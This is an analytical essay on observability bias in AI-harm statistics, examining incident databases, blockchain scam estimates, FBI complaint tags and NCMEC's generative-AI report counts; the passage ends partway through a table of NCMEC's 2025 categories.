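# Observability bias in the evidence on AI-enabled harms

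## How a harm becomes a statistic

AI-enabled harm is harm to people, property or institutions in which an AI system served as a tool or contributed by failing. For example, a fraudster might clone a woman's voice to get money from her father, or a driverless car might hit a cyclist. Regulators, insurers and researchers want to know how much of this harm happens, where it happens and whether it is getting worse. They usually rely on counts of police complaints, crash reports or entries in incident databases, which are public catalogs of AI harms usually compiled from news reports. These counts depend both on how much harm occurred and on what share of it the people counting learned about. That share can differ enormously between kinds of harm.

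Observability bias is the distortion of totals, rankings or trends that occurs because some harms are more likely than others to be recorded. A harm's recording probability is the chance that, if it occurred, it appears in a given data source. This probability depends on both the harm and the source. For example, the same voice-clone fraud may have a fair chance of appearing in a bank's files and almost none of appearing in a newspaper. A quiet sector is an area of life where AI-enabled harm can occur but no routine source would record it.

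### Ascertainment bias and the dark figure

The problem is much older than AI. Epidemiologists call it ascertainment bias, which the entry *Ascertainment bias* in the online reference work Catalog of Bias defines as data collection that makes some members of the target population less likely than others to be included in the results. One common cause is closer monitoring of some groups, often called surveillance bias. Another is uneven recording of what that monitoring finds.

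Geneticists encountered this kind of bias early. Wellcome Collection's *Genetics* listing has R. A. Fisher's *The effect of methods of ascertainment upon the estimation of frequencies* under 1934. A gene variant's penetrance is the share of carriers who develop the disease. If doctors mostly test families with several ill members, they will mostly find the families in which the variant does the most damage, and their estimate of penetrance will be too high, as *Influence of family history on penetrance of hereditary cancers* explains. General lists of such biases came later. Vineis, in *History of bias*, dates them to the 1970s, and Catalog of Bias traces its origins to a 1979 paper in which David Sackett listed 56 biases that might affect two standard types of epidemiological study.

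Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for offenses that occur but never enter official records. Haverkamp (2020), in *An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime*, traces the German term, *Dunkelziffer*, to Ōba, who took it from English in a thesis on incorrigible criminals, *Unverbesserliche Verbrecher und ihre Behandlung* (1908).

In a memoir published in 1831 and translated as *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (Quetelet, 1984), the Belgian astronomer and statistician Quetelet observed that the courts see only some crimes out of an "unknown sum total". He credited the Swiss writer Alphonse de Candolle with noticing the difficulty a year earlier. The memoir argues that criminal statistics are useless unless the ratio of known offenses to all offenses is nearly constant. Quetelet thought it was, but allowed it to differ by type of crime. For murder it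 would be close to one, because a person's disappearance would be noticed. It might be lower for poisonings, presumably because a poisoning can pass for a natural death. For petty theft it could be very low, because victims might overlook the offense, prefer not to complain, or never learn that anyone had wronged them.

By the 1960s there was an argument over whether the dark figure was a real quantity. Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, describe "realists", who wanted data to cover as much of the real crime as possible, and "institutionalists", who held that an act becomes a crime in any useful sense only through an organized, legitimate response to it. The institutionalists' point applies to AI too. Whether a faked video of a politician is a harm or a joke depends on how someone defines harm, and without a definition there is no true count for the records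 to fall short of. Once an analyst has fixed a definition, though, the shortfall is real. Biderman and Reiss's own conclusion is more useful. They argue that the first question about any new source, whether a survey or a police file, is which events it selects, and only then how many it brings to light.

### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit account of this selection for AI. It describes a funnel of six filters, all of which a harm must pass to reach a public incident database.

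First, somebody has to be able to detect the harm. A loan applicant rejected by a scoring model sees their own rejection but normally can't see that their neighbors were rejected too.

The next step is AI attribution, the judgment that AI played a part. The father who wired the money knows it is gone, but he may never learn that software produced the voice. If he goes to the police without knowing this, his loss enters the fraud statistics as an ordinary fraud, with no record that AI was involved. Attribution can also be incomplete, when AI's involvement is known but the developer is not. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that more than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, explained that when a scam spreads on Facebook, the coverage implicates Meta, but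 nobody reports which tool the scammers used.

The third filter is recording, which requires that a record be created and survive. A user may delete the conversation, or a company may overwrite its logs before anyone asks for them. The record must then reach someone who will report it, a step Mengesha and colleagues call disclosure. Companies and governments often have reasons to keep quiet; the paper mentions terrorism-related incidents that states suppress on grounds of national security. A compulsory report, which someone is legally obliged to file with an authority or clearinghouse, works mainly by increasing the share of records that are disclosed.

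The fifth filter is capture, which means the database has to pick up the report. A news-based database misses incidents at two points, because journalists cover only some incidents and contributors submit only some of the coverage. The last filter is scope. The report has to fit the database's definition of what it collects, and the choice of definition can change the count considerably. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident. Quoting the combined 14,530 as a count of harms would overstate its incident count by more than half.

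In Mengesha and colleagues' funnel, the harms most likely to be recorded include a fatal driverless-car collision that a regulator investigates and shocking output from an American chatbot that goes viral. Among the least likely is the harm from a credit-scoring model that penalizes residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone has identified the pattern.

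Because each filter acts on what the previous one let through, the biases multiply. In symbols:

recorded count = true count × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Here p₁ is the share of harms that pass detection, p₂ is the share of detected harms that pass attribution, and so on. The product of the six shares is the recording probability. Each share after the first counts only harms that passed the earlier filters, because the filters are not independent. Suppose people detect half of all harms and would disclose half of all harms. If both halves are the same dramatic harms, 50% pass both filters, but multiplying the two unconditional rates would give 25%.

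Six filters that each let most harms through can together keep most of them off the record. If each filter passes 70%, the surviving share falls from 70% to 49%, 34%, 24%, 17% and finally about 12%. Small differences between sectors compound in the same way. A sector where every filter passes 90% has 53% of its harms recorded, while a sector where every filter passes 50% has 1.6%. The first sector's advantage is less than twofold at each step, but after six steps it is 34 to 1. A single strict filter can also keep nearly all of a sector's harms off the record. If five filters pass 90% and one passes 1%, only 0.6% of the harms are recorded.

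The formula covers only losses, but databases also contain duplicates, general trend stories filed as incidents, and events wrongly blamed on AI, all of which can make a count too high. Mengesha and colleagues still expect recorded incidents to be a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because underreporting is so heavy. That seems right in general, though an analyst would want to check for duplicates before relying on it for any particular harm.

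### Three sectors and three errors

Three hypothetical sectors differ in the records they leave over one year. Sector A leaves good records, perhaps because the law requires them. Sector B leaves few. Sector C leaves almost none, and the handful of cases on file are there because a reporter happened to find them.

| Sector | Harms | Recording probability | Records | Share of records | Share of harm |
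|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 85% | 11% |
| B | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 14% | 56% |
| C | 30,000 | 0.1% | 30 | 0.4% | 33% |
| All | 90,000 | 7.8% | 7,030 | 100% | 100% |

An analyst who sees only the column of records can misjudge the total, the ranking of the sectors, and the trend. Correcting one of these errors may not correct the others.

The total of 7,030 recorded harms is too low by a factor of almost 13, since there were 90,000 harms. An analyst who corrects for underreporting will still be far off if they measure it only in sector A, where it is convenient to measure. If they find that 60% of sector A's harms reach the records and scale up all 7,030 records by that rate, they will estimate about 11,700 harms.

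The ranking is also wrong, since the order is A, B, C by records but B, C, A by harm. Ranking errors require unequal recording probabilities. If all three sectors had recorded 2% of their harms, the total would have been far too low, but each sector's share would have been correct. French courts held about five theft trials of men aged 21 to 25 for every three of men aged 35 to 40. In his memoir, Quetelet inferred that the propensity to steal stood in the same ratio, assuming that omissions were equally likely at both ages. But suppose the courts caught 10% of the younger men's thefts and only 6% of the older men's, because the older men were more practiced. Then the two groups stole equally often, and the five-to-three ratio reflects only the difference in how often they were caught.

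A change in recording probability can be mistaken for a trend in harm. If newspaper interest doubles sector B's recording probability to 4% while its harms fall by a fifth, to 40,000, its records still rise by 60%, from 1,000 to 1,600. Booth reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and Atherton attributes part of the rise to greater media scrutiny.

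A combined trend can mislead even when every recording probability stays constant. If harm in A falls by 10% and harm in C doubles, with B unchanged, total harm rises by 32%, but total records drop by 8% because most of them come from A.

Quetelet guarded against this kind of error by assuming a fixed ratio between recorded and unrecorded crime. His evidence was that French courts tried between 7,000 and 7,300 people a year on serious charges and consistently convicted about 61 in every 100. If the recorded part was that steady, the unrecorded part probably was too. This argument is reasonable for a stable series, but AI incident counts are far from stable. According to Haverkamp, criminologists accepted the "constant ratio law" until research on unreported crime overturned it in the middle of the twentieth century. Mengesha and colleagues use a more cautious version when they argue that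 trends are more reliable than levels, since a stable bias cancels out between two periods. Their method avoids the trouble with combined totals by looking at one narrowly defined harm at a time and estimating exposure (the number of opportunities for the harm to occur) separately, but it still requires the probability of a harm being recorded to stay constant.

### Why a larger dataset does not help

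Collecting more records through the same process reduces random error but does not correct observability bias. In the invented example, sector A accounts for 85% of the records, with a margin of sampling error of about plus or minus 0.8 percentage points, but only 11% of the harm. Ten times as many records would shrink the margin to 0.3 points, which would make the analyst more confident in an estimate that is still far too high.

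The genetics paper *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants* reports simulations of two-sibling families in which the true penetrance was 50%. Families entered the sample only if at least one sibling was ill. An estimator that accounted for this selection averaged 50%, though with only ten families it landed above 70% or below 30% about two times in five. The naive estimator, which ignored the selection, could never fall below 50% because at least one sibling in every pair was ill. It stayed far too high no matter how many families the researchers added.

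Better recording in a sector that is already well covered can make a dataset less representative. If sector A's recording probability rises from 60% to 90%, the dataset grows by 43% and the share of all harm it captures rises from 7.8% to 11%. But sector A then supplies 90% of the records, so the dataset shows where harm occurs less accurately than before.

A second database doesn't help much if it draws on the same sources. The OECD monitor has more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but both depend mainly on news, and Mengesha and colleagues think that their sources overlap substantially. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analyze 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database and warn that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or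 failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. After excluding duplicates and general stories, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the OECD monitor, and two and six in the AI Incident Database.

In all these cases, the records seldom contain information about the harms that were left out. *Studying the genetics of participation using footprints left on the ascertained genotypes* states that analysts usually cannot detect a survey's ascertainment bias from the sample alone. (The paper's subject is a rare exception, in which participants' DNA carries traces of who chose to take part.) The usual remedy is to reweight the sample using a characteristic whose distribution is known for both the sample and the whole population. The adjustment is imperfect, because the available characteristics are unlikely to capture everything that kept the missing cases out.

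## Reading fraud figures from blockchains and complaint forms

Some figures on AI-enabled fraud come from two large sources that don't depend on journalists. One is the public blockchain, the shared ledger that records every payment in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin. The other is the complaint form that a victim files with the authorities. Both yield totals in dollars, which people often quote side by side, but they leave out different cases. A blockchain records the payment even if the victim never notices the fraud, but only if the victim paid in cryptocurrency. A complaint can concern any kind of payment, but it exists only if the victim noticed the loss and reported it.

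### From an address to a total

A blockchain records the amount and time of each payment, along with the sending and receiving addresses. An address is like an account number with no name attached. The ledger doesn't mark payments as fraudulent, so analysts have to identify fraud using other sources.

*Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero, 2023) surveyed 12 studies of criminals' Bitcoin income and found that all used roughly the same method. The researchers in each study started with "seed" addresses known to have received victims' money, such as addresses that appeared in scam emails, on scam websites or in security companies' reports. Most then looked for other addresses with the same owner. They added up the deposits to all these addresses, sometimes after removing payments that looked unrelated, and converted the total into dollars.

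Analysts mostly find the further addresses through multi-input clustering. Someone who spends from several addresses in a single transaction has to sign with the private key of each one, so analysts assume that those addresses have one owner. If one transaction draws on addresses A and B, and another draws on B and C, then A, B and C form a cluster. If A is a known scam address, deposits to B and C also count as scam income. The assumption fails for CoinJoin transactions, in which unrelated people pool their payments for privacy, so analysts try to screen those out first.

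This procedure can miss most of the money. When Gomez and colleagues applied clustering to 141 criminal groups, they found no new addresses for 40% of them, probably because the criminals were deliberately avoiding clustering. The typical group had only one seed address. For 14 groups, the estimated lifetime income was less than $20.

The best evidence on the size of the shortfall comes from DeadBolt, a ransomware program that locks network storage devices until the owner pays. Gomez and colleagues first collected DeadBolt's addresses from two services that scan the internet for infected machines. They found that 34 addresses had received victims' money, which implied an income of $63,000. But DeadBolt's operators, unusually, published each victim's decryption key on the blockchain after payment, and the researchers used those publications to find nearly all the payments. The income was $2.47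 million, 39 times the first estimate. Every payment had been on the ledger from the start, but the first list of addresses had covered only 2.6% of them.

Clustering addresses can also overcount greatly. Many scammers collect money at an address provided by a cryptocurrency exchange, which holds the private keys for all of its customers. If an analyst clusters that address, the total may include deposits from thousands or millions of unrelated customers. Counting only direct deposits to that one address avoids this problem, but not every study did so.

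These results come from Bitcoin, but scam money has largely moved to other cryptocurrencies. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) puts stablecoins, tokens that track an ordinary currency such as the dollar, at 84% of the money flowing into frauds the company verified in 2025. Much of that money travels on blockchains such as Ethereum and TRON, where an ordinary transaction has only one sender, so analysts need other clues to group addresses. Today's scam totals therefore still miss addresses, but the factor of 39 doesn't apply to them.

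### How Chainalysis identifies AI

Chainalysis is an American company that sells blockchain data and tracing software. Its head of cyber threat intelligence told a US Senate committee that scammers took at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency worldwide in 2025 (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). The company expected the figure to pass $17 billion as it identified more scams, so both numbers are in circulation.

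Blockchain records don't show whether a scam used a deepfake, so Chainalysis looks for payments between a scam's addresses and sellers of AI tools, often Chinese vendors on Telegram who offer face-swap software, deepfakes and language models. It classifies scams with such payments as AI-linked and compares them with all other scams, which differ from them a great deal.

| Measure | AI-linked scams | Other scams | Ratio |
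|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average incoming transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven concludes that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The table fits the first claim better. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per payment for AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. This calculation is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it doesn't suggest that victims of AI-linked scams send more per payment.

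A few very large operations probably pull up the averages in the top row, and the typical operation probably earns much less. An AI-linked operation earning the median $4,838 a day would need almost two years to reach the $3.2 million average.

### Does AI explain the gap?

Chainalysis compared scammers who bought AI tools on the blockchain with different scammers who apparently didn't, and the buyers may have been richer to begin with. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* wrongly describes this comparison as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them".

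Suppose that organized groups take an average of $4 million per operation and small-time scammers take $400,000, with or without AI. If organized groups run 78% of the AI-linked operations and 9% of the rest, AI-linked operations average about $3.2 million and the others about $720,000. This reproduces the whole gap even though AI has no effect on anyone's income. The percentages are invented, but the testimony describes a broadly similar situation, in which Chinese crime syndicates buy everything from phone lists to laundering services, and AI tools are one item among many.

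Burns Koven's other comparisons support the same interpretation. Scams that used phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake websites and messages, were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. It seems much more likely that buying professional tools is a sign of a professional operation than that a phishing kit multiplies a given scammer's income by several hundred. If that holds for phishing kits, it should also hold for face-swap software.

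Some of the gap may also reflect how completely Chainalysis has labeled each operation's addresses. If it has labeled all fifty addresses of a large operation, it will see the full income and any payment to an AI vendor. With only one address labeled, it may see a small fraction of the income and will probably miss the payment, which makes the operation look both poorer and free of AI.

AI use that leaves no trace on the blockchain causes a different error. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through traditional payment channels, and some presumably use free ones. All of them end up in the comparison group, so the number of AI-linked scams understates how many scams use AI, perhaps by a lot. The effect on the gap between the $3.2 million and $719,000 averages is harder to predict. If AI raises income, hidden users raise the comparison group's average, and the true gap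 is wider. But if the hidden users are mostly small operators with a chatbot subscription, moving them to the AI group would lower that group's average and narrow the gap.

An analyst with Chainalysis's data could make a better comparison by following the same operations before and after their first payment to an AI vendor, or by comparing AI buyers with operations that bought phishing kits but no AI. Either method would remove much of the difference between professionals and amateurs. AI may well have a large effect, since a chatbot that can hold many conversations at once should bring in more payments per day. But the 4.5-fold gap isn't an estimate of that effect, and for now it is safest to treat it as a description of the kind of scammer who buys AI tools on the blockchain.

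### Why TRM Labs counts $35 billion

TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, reported about $35 billion in cryptocurrency sent to fraud schemes in 2025, at least double Chainalysis's total for the same year. TRM Labs verified $23 billion and added $12 billion from complaints, mainly through Chainabuse, a website it runs for reporting scam addresses. Its choice to count complaints accounts for most of the gap between the two totals, which is $21 billion if Chainalysis's figure is $14 billion, or $18 billion if it is $17 billion.

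That leaves between $6 billion and $9 billion unexplained. The $6.1 billion that TRM counts in pyramid and Ponzi schemes would cover the low end of that gap only if Chainalysis left all of it out. Chainalysis must count at least some of that money, because Burns Koven names high-yield investment programs, which are typically Ponzi schemes, among the largest categories in Chainalysis's data.

The more likely explanation is that each company has its own private list of scam addresses and its own threshold for adding to it. TRM estimates illicit cryptocurrency of all kinds, including fraud, by counting transfers to addresses it has attributed to illicit entities on five named blockchains. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) describes annual estimates of illicit activity that combine "evidentiary attributions" with a second category of data called Signals, so the companies may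 not mean the same thing by an identified scam. An outsider would need both lists to check this explanation, and the lists are a large part of what the companies sell. Academic work is more open, as 8 of the 12 studies that Gomez and colleagues surveyed had released their seed addresses.

TRM Labs has published two figures for crypto scam volume in 2025, $35 billion and about $30 billion. The $5 billion difference is more than a third of Chainalysis's lower total. The companies also disagree about the trend. Chainalysis calls 2025 a record year for crypto scams, while TRM's total fell from $38 billion to $35 billion. TRM warns against taking that decline at face value because victims report late.

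For most purposes, an analyst could say that the two companies identified between $14 billion and $23 billion in crypto scams in 2025, and that victims alleged another $12 billion. Leaving out the allegations would exclude many real victims, but adding them to the verified money would hide the difference in evidence.

Both companies have a commercial interest in how people read these numbers. TRM has more than 600 government agencies and financial institutions as customers. Burns Koven used the Senate testimony to recommend that government make more use of blockchain analysis, and a large total helps that case. But cryptocurrency businesses also buy these products and would rather hear that crime is a small part of the traffic. TRM's estimate that illicit activity makes up 1.2% of the blockchain volume it can attribute suits them. The companies therefore have a clearer reason to overstate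 how much of the world's fraud a blockchain can reveal than to inflate the totals.

### The FBI's AI tag

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes online complaints from anyone who thinks they are a victim of internet crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* covers 1,008,597 complaints with reported losses of $20.9 billion. It was the first edition to give losses for AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there is no earlier year for comparison. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with $893 million in losses, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses.

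The FBI tags a complaint as "AI related" if the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. The tag doesn't require evidence that anyone used AI, and a complaint that never mentions AI doesn't get it, even if the scammer used deepfakes.

The share of losses with the tag varies widely by type of crime. Each percentage below is the FBI's figure for AI losses divided by its figure for total losses from that type of crime.

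| Type of complaint | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
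| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

These dollar shares are more reliable than the corresponding complaint counts would be, because the FBI's breakdown by type covers about 89% of the AI-related losses but only about 60% of the AI-related complaints (13,496 of 22,364).

Victims of investment fraud have a much better chance of noticing AI than victims of business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending them money, often by posing as an executive or supplier. An investment scam may feature a deepfake video of a celebrity, which the victim can watch again after the money has gone. An accountant who gets a fluent email in the boss's name can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The sevenfold difference in reported AI use therefore doesn't show that AI matters seven times as much in investment fraud. If accountants are only a seventh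 as likely as investors to notice AI, scammers could be using it equally often in both crimes.

The FBI recognizes the problem but draws too strong a conclusion from its figures. Investment complaints that mention AI account for $632 million, while all investment fraud exceeds $8 billion. The FBI says this demonstrates that many victims don't realize the extent of AI's involvement. Many probably don't, but the same gap would appear if scammers had used no AI in the rest of the fraud. To separate the two possibilities, someone would have to examine the messages, videos and recordings behind complaints that don't mention AI.

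Reported losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, came to just over $5 million. This was about 0.6% of AI-related losses, although these scams may be the best-known AI fraud. The crime may be rarer than its fame suggests, or most victims may never suspect that the voice is cloned. Complaints from people aged 60 and over also mention AI less often than other complaints do (about 1.6%, compared with 2.4%). The complaint data can't show whether scammers use AI less against older people or older people are less likely to recognize it.

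Counting mentions of AI can also overstate AI-enabled fraud. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) found that references to AI in scam reports had grown about 25-fold since 2022, but that only about half of that growth came from scams that involved AI. The rest came from victims who had used ChatGPT or a similar tool to investigate a scam they had already encountered. A complaint to the FBI that says "I asked ChatGPT and it told me this was a fraud" would fit the FBI's definition of AI-related.

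Even TRM's narrower series, which rose about 13-fold, includes scams that only use AI as a lure. The company found that 17% of crypto scams with active websites claim to sell AI products, such as trading bots, but there may be no AI behind those websites. Such a scam is an AI-enabled harm only if the scammers used AI as a tool, yet its victims are almost certain to mention AI when they complain. This could help explain why investment fraud tops the FBI's table. The $632 million may include losses from many scams that sold nonexistent trading bots, and may omit losses from many deepfakes that nobody noticed.

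### Is cryptocurrency's share real?

Much of the evidence on AI-enabled fraud is about cryptocurrency. Observability bias is an obvious explanation, because analysts can search public blockchains but not private bank records. The rival explanation is that scammers who use AI actually prefer to collect in cryptocurrency. The FBI's data provides a partial test, because victims can report bank transfers and Bitcoin payments on the same form.

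Cryptocurrency dominates there too. Complaints that mention it account for $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses, or about 54%. Among complaints that mention AI, they account for 74% of losses. (The FBI prints this overlap twice with different values, $659 million in its AI table and $742 million in its cryptocurrency table. The higher value would make the share 83%.)

However, most of the connection between AI and cryptocurrency in these complaints comes from investment fraud, so the rise from 54% to 74% doesn't show that AI draws scammers toward cryptocurrency. Investment fraud makes up 71% of AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses, and about 84% of investment-fraud losses involve a mention of cryptocurrency, whether or not anyone mentions AI. If AI complaints of each type had the same cryptocurrency share as all complaints of that type, the overall share for AI complaints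 would be about 74%, which is the figure in the AI table. Even if the 83% is correct, only a modest excess is left to explain.

The 54% is the better evidence that cryptocurrency's prominence is partly real. Scammers have good reasons to like it, since payments cross borders and settle almost at once. In earlier testimony, Burns Koven (2025) described some types of scam as almost exclusively tied to cryptocurrency, most notably "pig butchering", in which a scammer builds a relationship with someone over weeks and steers them into a fake investment.

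The complaints have their own biases. A bank will often refund a fraudulent card payment, and the cardholder may then see no point in writing to the FBI. Someone who sent cryptocurrency to a scammer usually has nobody to ask for a refund, so they may be more likely to complain. This would inflate cryptocurrency's share of reported losses. But for the true share to be only 20%, a dollar lost in cryptocurrency would have to be nearly five times as likely to be reported to the FBI as any other dollar lost.

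The cryptocurrency tag is as loose as the AI tag, since any reference to virtual currency is enough for a complaint to receive it. Some losses may also be counted twice. The FBI lists $1.4 billion in complaints about recovery scams, in which someone offers to retrieve stolen cryptocurrency for a fee, and warns that these amounts may include what the victim lost in the original scam.

Even so, the comparison suggests that the blockchain totals are too low. The FBI's cryptocurrency investment complaints alone come to $7.3 billion, about half of Chainalysis's $14 billion for all crypto scams worldwide. IC3 serves mainly the United States, and many victims never complain, so those who do are unlikely to account for half of the world's losses.

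The complaints also show how much blockchain data misses, since between 61% and 66% of the FBI's AI-related complaints contain no reference to cryptocurrency, depending on the table used. Blockchain analysis could have found those cases only by luck. Business email compromise was the second most costly crime in the FBI's data, but under 3% of its losses involve cryptocurrency. If AI transformed that crime next year, Chainalysis and TRM Labs would see almost none of the change. These gaps count against TRM's view that its blockchain trends are "a reasonable proxy for how AI is reshaping crime more broadly", which it bases on the same actors and tactics being at work whether or not cryptocurrency is involved.

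So cryptocurrency's dominance is partly real, at least when measured in dollars. But most complaints to the FBI about AI-related fraud and abuse don't involve cryptocurrency.

### Questions to ask of a new figure

New totals for AI fraud appear every few weeks, usually in a headline or a press release. Readers can avoid most misreadings by asking a few questions about each total.

- What does the total cover? The OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, attributes $14 billion in losses to impersonation scams using AI. That is Chainalysis's total for all crypto scams, with or without AI or impersonation. Thomson Reuters made a similar slip with the FBI's data for 2024, giving $16.6 billion as losses from crypto scams when it was the total for every kind of internet crime. The part involving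 cryptocurrency was about $9.3 billion.

- Who decided that AI was involved, and how could they tell? TRM's crime report says that AI-enabled scam activity rose by roughly 500% in a year. It doesn't define the activity, so a reader can't know whether the number of scams rose sixfold, or their income, or the number of people mentioning AI.

- How many cases are behind it? Reported losses from AI scams in TRM's data jumped about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026. TRM adds that the base was very small and that the jump rests on a single outsized report.

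- Did somebody count this money or multiply it? The $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) is the Consumer Federation of America's scaled-up version of the FBI's $893 million.

- Would the same fraud be in the data if the victim had paid by bank transfer? For the FBI it could be. For a blockchain company the answer is nearly always no.

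- Is money a sensible measure of this harm? In 2025 the FBI received 355 AI-related complaints from people aged 17 or under. Their combined losses were $126,391, or about 0.01% of the AI total. The most common complaint from that age group, with or without AI, was extortion, and the FBI describes sextortion cases in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of a child. A ranking by dollars would put these cases close to the bottom.

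## Reading figures from compulsory reports

Unlike a complaint to the FBI, a compulsory report doesn't depend on the victim. A social media company must report suspected child abuse images even if the child doesn't know they exist, and a robotaxi operator must report a serious crash even if the people involved don't want it reported. For this reason, compulsory counts may be close to complete for some narrowly defined events, and people tend to treat them as close to complete in general. But the largest AI-labeled compulsory count to date misled the New York Times and the backers of a Senate bill for half a year.

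### How 67,000 reports became 1.5 million

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is an American nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline, a clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. Federal law requires US companies to report to the CyberTipline if they become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM), online enticement or child sex trafficking on their services. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for that year, more than 99% of them from companies.

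NCMEC has tracked reports linked to generative AI since 2023. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports for that year, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. If read as counts of AI-generated abuse images, these figures would suggest that the problem had grown more than 300-fold in two years.

Amazon AI Services filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and Amazon says none of them concerned AI-generated material. The company was checking data it had gathered to train its own models, and it removed what it found before training. *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in The Star, describes how software reduces each file to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images of real children.

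A scanner that accepted only identical hashes could miss cropped or compressed copies, so many scanners also accept near matches. A looser threshold finds more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which "yields a high percentage of false positives".

An invented example shows how much the threshold can matter when the dataset is very large. Suppose a company scans a billion images, of which 10,000 are known abuse images. With a strict threshold, it finds 8,000 of them and wrongly flags one innocent image in a million, so it makes 9,000 reports. With a loose threshold, it finds 9,900 and wrongly flags one innocent image in 10,000, so it makes 109,900 reports, 91% of them false. The loose threshold produces about twelve times as many reports but finds 24% more abuse images.

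Amazon's loose threshold means that an unknown and possibly large part of the 1.1 million reports involved no abuse material, let alone material made with AI. The threshold makes sense for Amazon, because the law punishes companies for failing to report, and throwing away some innocent pictures matters little when there are so many others to train on.

### One checkbox, several meanings

The CyberTipline's reporting form has a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI". According to the technical documentation, checking it means that a file contains content believed to be AI-generated. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the checkbox caused trouble because companies also use it when a user types a prompt asking for abuse material, when a user uploads an existing abuse image to an AI tool, and when a scan finds a known image in training data. A company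 can explain which it means in a free-text box, but doesn't have to. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports didn't even include the file in question or its hash.

The misreading began in July 2025, when the New York Times published a half-year figure of 485,000 AI-related reports. The article disclosed that 380,000 of these came from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI, which leaves about 30,000 from everyone else. But it didn't explain what Amazon was reporting, and its headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". A couple of months later, NCMEC published a blog post about the "alarming increase", again without a breakdown.

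A press release for a Senate bill then cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. The bill itself addressed a different problem, abuse material getting into AI models, for which Amazon's reports were fairly good evidence.

Two Bloomberg reporters corrected the record in January 2026 by getting Amazon to explain its reports. Pfefferkorn worked out that at least 78% of the half-year total involved no AI-generated material and urged NCMEC to redesign the form. NCMEC replied that a multi-year modernization was under way, but that the usefulness of any form depends on what companies choose to enter.

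It isn't clear how much NCMEC knew before January 2026, when it says it first learned about the false positives. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* (2026) includes a statement from Amazon that it warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports wouldn't contain enough information to act on. Both accounts could be true, since a report can lack the detail needed for an investigation without being false.

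The correction may have gone a little too far. Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated abuse material were "very low-volume", partly because the CyberTipline's director had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". NCMEC's fuller figures, published two months later, are hard to reconcile with that remark.

### What was in the other 400,000 reports

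Subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million reports from the total of 1.5 million leaves about 400,000. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) sorts these by how AI was involved, and each figure is a minimum.

| AI's role in the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and writing a prompt | 30,000 |
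| Users putting an abuse file through an AI tool without a prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |
| An AI link, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 |
| Sum of the categories | 330,000 |

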